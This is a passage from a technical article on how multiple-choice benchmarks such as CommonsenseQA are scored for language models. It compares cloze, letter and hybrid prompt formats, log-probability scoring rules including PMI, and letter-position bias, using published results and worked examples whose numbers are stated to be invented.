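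The prompt also needs a separator between solved examples, and Gu and colleagues use two line breaks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only this separator, among reasonable single characters, shifted accuracy enough to put any model in first place. Naming the separator in the prompt consistently raised accuracy.

Wording seems to matter much less once the prompt has good examples. Gu and colleagues tested three variants of a prompt. One replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer" and added a line break, another swapped three of the five examples, and the third did both. On three other question sets and five models, the average over the original and its variants was never more than 1.4 points from the original's score. They did not report this check for CommonsenseQA, and all their variants still looked like a normal quiz.

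### Which results hold for newer models

Nearly all large language models now predict text from left to right, so the two methods built on masked models can't be used with them directly. A left-to-right model can't use an answer that comes later to predict a missing word in the question. The closest substitute is the PMI correction, which divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt.

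Rewriting questions as statements also helps left-to-right models less than masked models. GPT-2 gained the least of all the models Dou and Peng tested. Their explanation is that in a masked model the option affects the probability of every word in the sentence, while in GPT-2 it affects only the words after it. When the blank is at the end, the score depends on the option's own words, as it does after a question. A 20-point gain from rewriting alone is therefore unlikely for a base model of 2026.

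The bare question still worked poorly as a prompt as of 2025. The 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested averaged 39.7% on it without examples. The newest family, Qwen3 (2025), did worst. Its ten models scored between 27% and 36%, while the Llama and Mistral models scored between 39% and 55%. Half of the 22 models were instruction-tuned, and most of those scored only a few points higher than their base versions.

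For models that write out their answers, the wording of the prompt may now matter less. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They concluded that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from the grading, which often missed correct answers that were worded differently, and that the models were more robust than people had believed. One of the grading methods they blame is scoring by log-probability, so their result gives little reason to expect stable scores from a base model tested in the cloze format.

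## Scoring each answer by its probability

In the cloze format, the model assigns a log-probability to each option, and the simplest rule is to pick the option with the highest one. This rule lowers accuracy on CommonsenseQA because it favors short answers and common words. Testers can correct for this in several ways, and the choice of correction changes GPT-2's accuracy by about ten points. With some newer models, it determines which of two models scores higher.

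### The four scores

Write *q* for the prompt with the question, *a* for the text of an option, and P(*a* | *q*) for the probability that the model gives *a* right after *q*. Write *n* for a neutral prompt, which ends the same way as *q* but has no question in it. The four usual scores are:

- raw score = log P(*a* | *q*)
- per-token score = log P(*a* | *q*) ÷ number of tokens in *a*
- per-character score = log P(*a* | *q*) ÷ number of characters in *a*
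- PMI score = log P(*a* | *q*) − log P(*a* | *n*)

The tester picks the option with the highest score. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so the PMI score measures how many times more probable the option becomes when the model is given the question.

For CommonsenseQA, Holtzman and colleagues use "the answer is:" as the neutral prompt. They score "hen house" once after "Where would I not want a fox? the answer is:" and once after "the answer is:" alone. The second score measures how probable the phrase is as an answer when no question is given. They found that probability estimates with no prompt at all vary wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to score isolated phrases and many of the options are very rare on the web.

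Researchers have published results using all four scores, often without saying which they used. Brown and colleagues used the per-token score for most of their GPT-3 tests. The developers of the Llama models use the per-character score by default, and so does the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used free program from the research group EleutherAI. The program reports the raw accuracy as "acc" and the per-character accuracy as "acc_norm". Its developers argue that the number of tokens in an answer depends on the tokenizer, while the number of characters doesn't. Gu and colleagues reply that this hardly matters, since the score only has to rank the options of one question for one model, which has one tokenizer. They add that the per-character score favors "yes" over "no" in yes-or-no questions simply because "yes" is a letter longer.

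### A worked example

One CommonsenseQA question is "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The table shows four of its answer options. The log-probabilities are invented, and the character counts include the space before each option.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | Raw score (after the question) | After "the answer is:" | Per-token score | Per-character score | PMI score |
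|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 3 | 15 | −12.9 | −19.4 | −4.30 | −0.86 | 6.5 |
| coffee cup | 2 | 11 | −8.0 | −11.0 | −4.00 | −0.73 | 3.0 |
| cup | 1 | 4 | −5.0 | −7.0 | −5.00 | −1.25 | 2.0 |
| puddle | 2 | 7 | −8.6 | −12.1 | −4.30 | −1.23 | 3.5 |

"Cup" gets the highest raw score because it is a short, common word, more likely than "whirlpool bath" after almost any question. "Coffee cup" scores highest under both length corrections. The second word of a familiar phrase is easy to predict from the first, so it lowers the total only slightly but still counts in full when the tester divides by the length.

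Only the PMI score ranks "whirlpool bath" first. The phrase is unlikely after the question, but it is far less likely after "the answer is:" alone. Adding the question multiplies its probability by about 665 (e^6.5), compared with 33 for "puddle" and 7 for "cup".

### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the failure of the raw score to what they call surface form competition. A person taking the test chooses among the listed options, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. If the question asks what someone could use to get under water, the model may well give most of the probability to "bathtub", "bath", "tub" and "pool", none of which is listed. The listed option "whirlpool bath" expresses the same idea but gets only the small probability of its own wording.

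Another of their examples shows a problem unrelated to answer length. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, and it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability, though both names refer to the same country.

An option such as "cup" loses probability to other wordings, such as "a cup", "mug" and "glass". This changes the model's choice only if some options lose a larger fraction of their probability than others. The right answer is at a disadvantage when it has more synonyms than the distractors, or when its wording in the list is unusual. That may happen often in CommonsenseQA, because the right answers are ConceptNet entries and few people would phrase an answer that way.

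The PMI correction helps because, by Bayes' rule, P(*a* | *q*) ÷ P(*a* | *n*) equals P(*q* | *a*) ÷ P(*q*), if all the probabilities come from one consistent model and the neutral prompt carries no information. The question is the same for all five options, so ranking them by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by how strongly each one predicts the question, which Tamborrino and colleagues measured directly with a masked model. Both "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" would predict a question about submerging oneself, and neither would lower the other's score.

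### What the correction gains on CommonsenseQA

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scores without solved examples on the development set:

| Model | Raw score | Per-token score | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion weights | 38.6% | 38.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |

The standard error of each figure is about 1.4 points, so the gains from PMI (9.2 and 5.7 points) are real. With the largest GPT-3, the PMI score was best or tied for best on ten of the sixteen sets of questions tested. The gain on CommonsenseQA is smaller when the prompt has examples. With four examples, the largest GPT-3 got 69.1% with the raw score and 72.0% with PMI.

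The per-token score did no better than the raw score on GPT-2 and did worse on the largest GPT-3. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, shows why. He ran the 1.6-billion-weight GPT-2 on the same 1,221 questions and looked separately at those where the right answer is the shortest option and those where it is the longest. Guessing would get 20% of either group right.

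| Score | Accuracy when the shortest option is right (213 questions) | Accuracy when the longest option is right (266 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 51.6% | 25.2% |
| Per token | 17.8% | 55.3% |
| PMI | 31.5% | 57.1% |

The raw score favors short options. The per-token score overcorrects so much that it does worse than guessing when the right answer is short. PMI also does better on long answers than on short ones, but the difference is smaller than with the per-token score.

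Dividing by length has some logic. Holtzman and colleagues point out that tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. If so, the number of tokens in an answer is a crude measure of how improbable the answer is in general, which PMI measures directly. It is too crude for answers of one to three tokens, where one extra token can halve the score.

Kumar's overall figures for this GPT-2 were 37.2% with the raw score, 33.8% per token and 47.9% with PMI. The raw and PMI figures are close to those of Holtzman and colleagues, but the per-token figure is almost five points lower for the same model and questions. The difference presumably comes from the wording of the prompt.

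### The flipped COPA test

PMI could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to synonyms, so Holtzman and colleagues looked for a test without competition between synonyms. They used COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a set of two-option questions about causes and effects. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The second is right, since bars usually close at a fixed time.

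They reversed such items so that the two candidate causes come first, as "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the model scores the same words, "the bar closed", after each. The candidates no longer compete, because the scored text is identical in both cases.

The bar item shows the effect. In the original order, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. The second wording is about 50 times less probable, although it explains the closing just as well. In the flipped order, GPT-3 gave "the bar closed" a log-probability of about −12 after either wording.

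On flipped COPA, the raw score, the per-token score and PMI all give exactly the same accuracy. This has to happen with any model. The scored text has the same length and the same probability after the neutral prompt for both candidates, so dividing by one or subtracting the other cannot change which candidate wins. The agreement is therefore no evidence for surface form competition. The informative comparison is between the raw score on the original items and the score on the flipped ones. If competition is what holds the raw score back, flipping should bring it up to about the level of PMI. These are averages over the eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that Holtzman and colleagues tested:

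| Items | Score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Per token | 71.0% |
| Original | Raw | 71.9% |
| Original | PMI | 74.8% |
| Flipped | Any of the three | 72.7% |

Flipping added less than a point to the raw score, while PMI added almost three. For the largest model, flipping lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%, and PMI on the original items got 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the raw and per-token scores lag behind, but their results support this only weakly. They attribute the shortfall to flipping, which makes the sentences less natural. "So" is not an exact inverse of "because", and a pronoun can end up before the noun it refers to. This may well be true, but then the test can't separate the benefit of removing the competition from the harm done by the awkward wording.

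### A different explanation for the same formula

Kumar arrived at the same formula for a different reason. He argues that a fair scoring rule should rate all five options equally when the prompt contains no question, because nothing then favors any of them. A language model's probabilities need not meet this condition, because some phrases are more common than others in its training text. Subtracting each option's log-probability after the neutral prompt makes the scores equal when there is no question, whether or not any option has synonyms.

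On this account, "whirlpool bath" loses because it is a rare phrase. According to Holtzman and colleagues, it loses because "bathtub" takes some of its probability. The two explanations overlap, since a phrase is often rare because people usually say something else. Both predict that PMI will help, so the accuracy gains on CommonsenseQA are not evidence for one over the other. The explanations differ on what else should work. If synonyms are the problem, adding them to the candidates should help, and so should making the model put all its probability on the listed options.

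### Letting other wordings count

*CASE* (Chen, Ravi and Shwartz, 2023) used the first of these remedies as part of a larger method. A language model wrote up to 100 free-form answers to each question. A program then matched each answer to the listed option it most resembled and discarded any that fitted none. Each option got the highest score of any wording in its group, so an awkwardly phrased option could still be chosen if its group included a better wording.

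The other part of the method gives more weight to important words. In "The woman hired a lawyer because she decided to sue her employer", the word "sue" matters more than "decided". To find such words, the program looks for paths in ConceptNet between words in the answer and words in the question. It multiplies a word's probability by a larger weight when the connection is strong.

With the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 as the scoring model, the raw score reached 69.0% accuracy on COPA. Weighting alone raised this to 70.4%, other wordings alone raised it to 72.4%, and the two together raised it to 73.8%. The extra wordings helped more than the weighting, which gives some support to the competition explanation. Accuracy rose to 78.2% when GPT-3 wrote the wordings instead, but that result is harder to interpret because GPT-3 is the stronger model and its free answers partly answer the question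 for GPT-2.

The method isn't clearly better than the simpler correction, plain PMI. Its best accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, was 35.2%. Holtzman and colleagues had reached 46.0% with plain PMI and a GPT-2 of the same size, though with a different prompt and apparently a different part of the dataset.

Chen and colleagues did not test on CommonsenseQA because, they say, weighting words would be trivial when the answer is a single word. This is only partly true, since many of the answers have more than one word. A better reason to leave it out is that a weight based on ConceptNet would mostly help to rule out the distractor that the worker made up, a shortcut that the leaderboard already forbids.

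### Measuring the probability on the options

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested the second remedy in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They also pointed out that nobody had measured surface form competition itself. Earlier papers had inferred it from gains in accuracy, which can have other causes.

The amount of competition in a question is defined as the probability that the model gives to all unlisted wordings of the five options. Nobody can compute this exactly, because that would require listing every wording. But it can't exceed the probability left over after the listed options. If the five options together get 0.9, the competition is at most 0.1.

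This leads to a simple check for a single question. Suppose "whirlpool bath" gets 0.55 and "puddle" gets 0.35, so 0.1 is left over. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, competition can't have changed the choice if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. (The check assumes that no option is the beginning of another, which holds for all but 5 of the 500 CommonsenseQA questions they used.)

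When the prompt contains only the question, the check almost never rules out competition. In the invented example, the four options together get about 0.7% of the probability. The real figures are as low or lower. Without solved examples, five of the six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested gave the CommonsenseQA options less than 0.2% on average, and the check could not rule out competition on any question. But the check can't measure how much competition there was. It was not necessarily strong, because most of the leftover probability presumably goes to text that is no answer at all, such as "I think" or the start of another question.

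To raise the probability on the options, they listed the options in the prompt and added solved examples. The table gives the results on the first 500 development questions, with one solved example in the prompt. Each cell shows the total probability on the options, then the accuracy with the raw score. The two formats that list the options are the hybrid format, in which the model still scores the answer texts, and the letter format.

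| Model | Question only | Hybrid format | Letter format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 1.6%, 57.4% | 75.8%, 35.4% | 97.3%, 18.4% |
| GPT-3 curie (base) | 1.7%, 52.4% | 71.3%, 37.6% | 98.7%, 19.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 4.6%, 63.5% | 85.6%, 51.3% | 98.5%, 48.3% |
| davinci-instruct-beta (instruction-tuned) | 5.6%, 65.3% | 83.9%, 60.6% | 97.7%, 51.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | 9.5%, 69.0% | 99.0%, 87.8% | 99.5%, 86.8% |
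| text-davinci-003 (further trained) | 13.6%, 71.4% | 93.0%, 79.8% | 99.95%, 79.4% |

OPT is a family of models from Meta, and davinci is the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. FLAN-T5 is a Google model whose training included CommonsenseQA, so its accuracy does not count as a result without fine-tuning.

When the options are listed, every model puts nearly all its probability on them, but accuracy rose for two models and fell for the other four. OPT 30B put 97.3% of its probability on the five letters, yet its accuracy was no better than guessing. Probability lost to unlisted wordings therefore does not fully explain what limited the base models' accuracy.

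The experiment does not refute the competition explanation, because listing the options seems to have changed more than the competition. Base models of that time had trouble with lists of lettered options, and this may have lowered accuracy more than removing the competition raised it. The experiment does show that the share of probability on the options is a poor guide to how much a model knows. In a related experiment on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models that saw the options without the question put 67% of their probability on the options, on average. Adding the question raised that share by only about three points but raised accuracy by twelve. So the list mostly shows the model which strings are candidates, and the question does more to help it pick the right one.

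PMI scoring removes the competition between different wordings of an answer, but it also introduces competition between questions. It ranks options by how strongly each predicts the question, so an option that answers many questions has to spread its probability over all of them. For example, "kitchen" is the right answer to thousands of household questions, so it predicts any one of them only weakly and gets a lower PMI score.

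### When the correction lowers accuracy

In the same experiments, PMI helped nearly every time the prompt contained only the question. Zero-shot gains on CommonsenseQA were about 4 to 7 points. The exception was OPT 30B with four examples, which fell from 64.0% to 62.6%. When the prompt listed the options, PMI usually lowered scores. With one example in the hybrid format, davinci fell from 51.3% to 29.2%. A likely reason is that the list has already made rare phrases probable. The neutral prompt contains no list, so subtracting its log-probabilities corrects for rarity that no longer matters and favors the rarest phrase. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried a neutral prompt that included the list, but it did worse than the usual one.

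Some question sets don't suit PMI even when the prompt has no list. Holtzman and colleagues found three:

| Question set | What the model chooses | Raw score | Per-token score | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | the ending of a short description | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | the answer to a school science question | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| BoolQ | "yes" or "no" to a question about a passage | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

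The figures are for the largest GPT-3. In HellaSwag, GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings, and many of them are strange. A strange ending is improbable even without the description, and PMI subtracts this useful evidence. In ARC-Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases from science lessons, so an answer that is probable without the question is more likely to be right. BoolQ was too hard for most of the models. On several of the smaller ones, the most accurate scoring method ignored the question and reached 62.2%. Only the largest GPT-3 with PMI did clearly better.

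CommonsenseQA differs from the first two because its wrong options are ordinary concepts, mostly from the same source as the right one. How common an option is in general has little to do with whether it is right, so subtracting it loses little useful information.

Kumar's solution is to subtract only part of the neutral log-probability:

scaled PMI score = log P(*a* | *q*) − *g* × log P(*a* | *n*)

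*g* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the model's next-token probabilities are after the question and after the neutral prompt. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, *g* is 1 and every option scores zero. If they don't overlap at all, *g* is 0 and each option keeps its raw score. The version of this measure that worked best multiplies the two probabilities of each token in the vocabulary, takes the square root, and adds up the results. In the worked example, "whirlpool bath" scores highest when *g* is above about 0.64, and "cup" scores highest below that.

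The scaling mainly prevents PMI from lowering accuracy. On PIQA, a set of questions about practical tasks, plain PMI lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 70.7% to 60.0%, while the scaled version kept it at 70.8%. On CommonsenseQA, scaling raised accuracy from 47.9% to 49.7%, or about 22 questions. A second way of comparing the probabilities, which adds up the differences between them, gave 46.2%, worse than plain PMI. The gain of about two points depends on which comparison the tester picks, so it is not a strong reason to prefer the scaled version on this dataset.

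### Fifteen newer models

Gu and colleagues compared all four scores on 15 base models from 2023 and 2024, with 1 to 70 billion weights. They tested the models on the whole development set, using the cloze format with five solved examples and "Answer:" as the neutral prompt.

| Score | Models for which it was best | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 of 15 | 66.6% |
| Per token | 1 of 15 | 65.3% |
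| Per character | 5 of 15 | 67.6% |
| PMI | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 68.4% |

The averages differ by at most about three points, far less than the ten-point gain on GPT-2. The difference is probably smaller mostly because the examples show the model that a short phrase should follow. Gu and colleagues recommend PMI for CommonsenseQA because, they say, its answers are often unexpected phrases, and they too cite "whirlpool bath". On average, PMI scored 0.6 points below the best scoring method for each model.

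PMI fell more than a point behind the best score for only four models, and these were the four strongest in the comparison, judged by their average over ten question sets. The gap was 4.3 points for Llama 3 8B. The pattern may arise because stronger models learn more from the examples about how the answers are worded, so the general rarity of a phrase affects their scores less. But PMI still penalizes common phrases in full, because its neutral prompt has no examples. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. If the pattern holds for models newer than Llama 3, PMI is a poor default for them in the few-shot cloze format.

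The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between models. With the per-character score, Llama 3 8B got 74.2% and the older Llama 2 7B got 72.7%. With PMI, Llama 3 8B got 69.9% and Llama 2 7B got 74.2%. OLMo-7B-0424 ranged from 59.0% with the per-token score to 71.6% with the raw score. When one base model beats another by three points on CommonsenseQA, readers need to know whether both results used the same score and whether the lead holds with other scores.

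Checking this takes little computation. For each option, the tester needs only its length in tokens and characters and two log-probabilities, one after the question and one after the neutral prompt, so the model scores ten short pieces of text per question instead of five. If the tester saves these numbers, all four accuracies can be computed later without running the model again. The tester should choose which score to report in advance or on the training questions, because picking the best of the four on the development set would raise every model's accuracy a little, and more for a model like OLMo-7B-0424, whose four results are far apart.

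## Listing the options and scoring the letters

In the cloze format, a language model scores each answer text without the other four in the prompt. This can hurt on a CommonsenseQA question such as "How does a bishop move from one place to another?", whose options are "church", "cathedral", "in a car", "chess game" and "queen". Given only the question, a model may well put most of its probability on "diagonally". Listing the options makes it much easier to tell that the bishop is a clergyman and that the answer is "in a car".

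### Two ways to list the options

The letter format gives each option a letter:

```
Question: How does a bishop move from one place to another?
 A. church
 B. cathedral
 C. in a car
 D. chess game
 E. queen
Answer:
```

The tester compares the probabilities of the five letters as the next token. The hybrid format lists the options without letters, and the tester scores the answer texts, as in the cloze format:

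```
Question: How does a bishop move from one place to another?
- church
- cathedral
- in a car
- chess game
- queen
Answer:
```

The letter format takes the least computing time because one run of the model gives the probabilities of all five letters. The cloze and hybrid formats need a run for each option.

Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list so that the prompt contains the same tokens that the tester scores, since the letter after "Answer:" also follows a space.

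Both formats require the model to answer with one of the listed options. In the letter format, the model must also keep track of which letter belongs to which option. The hybrid format removes that requirement because the model only has to repeat a phrase from the prompt, but the score again depends on how the answers are worded.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) showed how much the wording of the answers matters by testing Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on program code, on three question sets. Randomly changing the capitalization of the answers lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points in the cloze format and 1.3 points in the letter format. Adding random spaces lowered it by 10.3 and 0.5 points, respectively. The model could still interpret the altered answers, but it gave them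 low probabilities as text.

### Symbol binding

Robinson and colleagues use the term "symbol binding" for a model's ability to link each letter to its option. A model that has it should choose the same option whatever the order of the list. GPT-3 often failed to do this. In one example, they asked it what plants greenhouses are great for, with the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, which was pizza. When they reversed the list, it still favored A, which was now French beans.

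They measured the ability on 100 questions from OpenBookQA. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and the model answered each question in all 24. For each question, they calculated the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer, counting by the option's content and not its letter. The model's score is the average of these shares. A model that always answers A gets 25%, the lowest possible score, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. The score measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that always chose the longest option would get 100%.

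Codex and the largest InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, were far more consistent than the other models. The original GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two. GPT-2, a smaller InstructGPT and CodeParrot (a GPT-2 with further training on code) all scored close to 25%. Solved examples in the prompt made the models more consistent.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps, because programs constantly use short names that stand for something else. Training on code was not enough for CodeParrot, and they think size matters too. With so few models, this is only a plausible guess.

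The effect on accuracy is easier to see. They tested three of the models on OpenBookQA with five solved examples, using the raw, per-token and PMI scores in the cloze format. The table gives the best of these:

| Model | Best cloze score | Letter format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT score one point apart in the cloze format and 36 points apart in the letter format. InstructGPT probably did not know much more elementary science than GPT-3, so most of the 36 points must come from its greater skill with the letter format. A low score in that format can therefore be a poor measure of what a model knows.

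On CommonsenseQA, Robinson and colleagues reported results only for Codex:

| Solved examples | Best cloze score | Letter format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| 79 | 78.6% | 83.2% |

The comparison slightly favors the cloze format, since the researchers picked its best score after seeing the results. Scoring the letters still gave results 3.5 to 5.8 points higher. On the hidden test set, Codex scored only 76.6% with letters, too far below 83.2% to be chance. The researchers doubted that Codex had memorized the public questions, because it should then have done well in the cloze format too.

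Letters did worse than the cloze format on four of the paper's 20 question sets, including RiddleSense, a set of five-option riddles on which Codex got 67.6% with letters and 79.8% in the cloze format without examples. The paper attributes this to the short answers in three of the four sets, often single words, which make the cloze format less sensitive to how an answer is worded. This may be part of the reason, but CommonsenseQA answers average only 1.5 words and letters still did better there.

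### Bias towards letters and positions

A model with weak symbol binding tends to favor a particular letter, such as A, or a position in the list, such as the last. The hybrid format removes the letters, but a model can still favor a position.

The simplest test for letter bias, which needs no extra runs, is to count how often the model chose each letter and compare the counts with the answer key. If the right answer is C for about a fifth of the questions and the model chose C for half of all questions, it is biased toward C. A more direct test is to shuffle the options, run the questions again and count how many of the chosen answers change. Testing all 120 orders of the five options would take 146,520 prompts on the CommonsenseQA development set.

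Bias towards a letter makes scores understate what models know, more so for some models than for others. It rarely raises a score. Gu and colleagues point out that the right answers in the usual benchmarks are spread fairly evenly over the letters, so a model that always answers B does about as well as one that guesses at random.

A common remedy is to present each question in several orders and combine the results. With cyclic orders, the last option moves to the front each time until every option has had every letter once, so five options need five prompts. Robinson and colleagues describe how the developers of Atlas, a model that looks up documents, did this on MMLU and added up each option's probabilities. The example below applies the method to the greenhouse question, with invented probabilities.

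| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pizza 0.50 | lollipop 0.15 | French beans 0.35 |
| 2 | French beans 0.70 | pizza 0.10 | lollipop 0.20 |
| 3 | lollipop 0.45 | French beans 0.40 | pizza 0.15 |

The model scores A highest in all three orders, so it is right in one of them. Summing each option's scores across the orders gives the right answer, French beans, with 1.45 against 0.80 for lollipop and 0.75 for pizza. Each option is listed as A once, so the bias towards A cancels out.

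Lee and colleagues also mention taking a majority vote over the orders, which fails here because each option gets one vote. Adding up probabilities uses more information, but a vote also works when the tester sees only the model's written answers. Other researchers have reduced the bias by training the model further, but that produces a different model from the one the tester meant to measure.

A tester should say whether the score comes from combining the option orders or from averaging the accuracy over separate orders. In the greenhouse example, combining the orders gives the right answer, while the average accuracy is one third.

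Gu and colleagues considered cyclic orders for their standard but decided that the small gain in reliability was not worth the computing time. This seems reasonable for strong models and for large differences between models. If two models are two points apart, testing all five cyclic orders is a way to check the difference that takes little computing time.

Solved examples can also introduce bias. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favored answers that appeared often or last in the examples. This bias may explain Llama-3.2-1B's results in tests by Lee and colleagues, who chose their examples at random. When answering by letter, the model got 51.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions right with no examples, 30.4% with one, and 28.7% with ten. Its score in the cloze format, however, kept rising with more examples.

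### The 30-point gap on CommonsenseQA

In a preprint dated February 2026, Lee and colleagues compared the letter and cloze formats. They scored all 22 of their models by probability, including the instruction-tuned ones, and used the per-token score in the cloze format. These are the averages without solved examples for seven of their eight question sets:

| Question set | Task | Letters | Cloze |
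|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | continue a description | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | practical tasks | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | resolve a reference | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Their explanation is that the cloze format suits tasks in which the answer continues a text, since models are trained to continue text, while the letter format suits questions that require comparing the options. The pattern fits this well, but much of it depends on the prompts having no examples. Without examples, ten of the 22 models scored between 25% and 26% on HellaSwag with letters, about the 25% expected from guessing. One of them, Mistral-Small-24B, rose from 25.2% to 81.6% with five examples. With five examples,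 eight of the 22 did better on HellaSwag with letters than in the cloze format, including the base version of Qwen3-14B, which got 88.9% with letters and 80.0% with cloze. So strong models can compare endings well once the prompt makes the task clear.

On CommonsenseQA, examples mostly help the cloze format. The averages over the same 22 models are:

| Solved examples | Letters | Cloze, per-token score |
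|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| 1 | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 69.6% |

The gap between the letter and cloze prompts falls from 30 points with no examples to 10 with one and 5 with five. Most of the gap without examples therefore has little to do with whether the model sees the options. The letter prompt also had the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", while the cloze prompt was the bare question.

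Lee and colleagues did not use the PMI correction, which also explains some of the gap. PMI's effect has to be estimated from other studies. Holtzman and colleagues found that PMI beat the per-token score by 9.3 points on both GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 without examples. If newer models gain as much, PMI would close roughly a third of the 30-point gap. The gains from PMI and from examples overlap because both reduce the harm from odd wording, so they can't simply be added.

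Gu and colleagues tested 15 models with five examples, and PMI averaged three points above the per-token score. That would close more than half of the remaining five-point gap on average. But PMI does not help the strongest models. Llama 3 70B got 75.8% with PMI, 77.1% without it and 83.2% with letters. The base version of Qwen3-14B got 86.3% with letters and 75.0% in the cloze format with five examples, and PMI probably wouldn't help it much either. For strong models, listing the options seems to add five to eleven points on CommonsenseQA. Most of the other 20 or so points in the zero-shot comparison come from a poor cloze prompt and the choice of score.

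Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the format separately for each question. They trained a small classifier on cases where a model did better in one format than in the other. On CommonsenseQA this gained only 0.7 points on average over always using the better format. A classifier trained on human judgments about which format suits a question lost 0.25 points. The gains were much larger on PIQA and WinoGrande, but by their description the classifier receives the position of the right answer, so it could learn to pick whichever format the model gets right. Those gains are therefore weak evidence that testing in a single format understates the models' ability.

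### When a model learns to use letters

Many base models can't use the letter format. With five examples, eight of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested got between 18% and 21% on CommonsenseQA with letters, which is no better than guessing. The same eight got between 51% and 73% in the cloze format, so it would be wrong to conclude from the letter scores alone that they had no everyday knowledge.

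Gu and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU repeatedly during its training. Early on, the model was guessing in the letter format while its cloze score was already rising. After about 400 billion training tokens, it began to use the letters. Its letter score then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off.

The 400 billion figure comes from one model and one set of questions, and it does not carry over to others. An earlier OLMo model of the same size still got only 20.8% on CommonsenseQA with letters at the end of training. Larger models don't always score higher, either. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest base model that Lee and colleagues tested, got 62.6% with letters and five examples, compared with 29.6% for the larger Llama-3.2-1B. The training text presumably matters a lot, since some developers include far more multiple-choice questions than others.

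A developer who is still training a model has a practical reason to care about this. Suppose the developer trains several small models on different text collections and wants to use the best collection for a large model. A useful test has to show differences between the small models early and reliably. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared test setups by how well they do this. They used three criteria:

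- Scores should rise as training goes on. The measure is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- Scores should stand clear of chance. The measure is the gap between the best model's final score and guessing, divided by how much scores fluctuate over the last five saved versions of each model.
- The ranking of the models should be stable from one saved version to the next.

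The 26 models in the study each had 2 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens in a single language. The tests were in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, whereas CommonsenseQA is in English. Only the Finnish and Norwegian benchmarks allowed a comparison of formats, and only the Norwegian one included the hybrid format.

Qian and colleagues paired setups that differed only in format and counted how often each format did better on the three criteria. For the 2B models, the cloze format won 76% of its comparisons and the letter format won 20%. On the first criterion, the letter format won only 2%.

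Qian and colleagues then repeated the comparison on saved versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cloze format still won 61% of its comparisons, but the letter format's win rate rose to 38%. On stable ranking, the letter format rose from 33% to 71%. In Norwegian, the hybrid format did best for these larger models. The researchers call the differences between small and large models suggestive, because they tested only three large ones.

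The effects of size and training can't be separated in this result, because the small models trained on only 100 billion tokens and the larger ones on 6 to 15 trillion. OLMo-7B-0424 began to use letters after 400 billion tokens, so a 2B model with much more training might do well with letters too.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria reward a steady, clear signal, which a test can give while measuring something narrow. But the choice of setup matters. In one of their examples, two reasonable setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The setups differed in both the format and how they turned probabilities into a score, so the format was only part of the cause.

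### Scoring the written answers of chat models

A chat model normally gives the user a written reply rather than a set of probabilities, and some companies don't give outsiders the probabilities needed to score the letters directly. Testers therefore usually put the question and its lettered options in the user's message, ask for a letter, and use a short program to find the letter in the reply.

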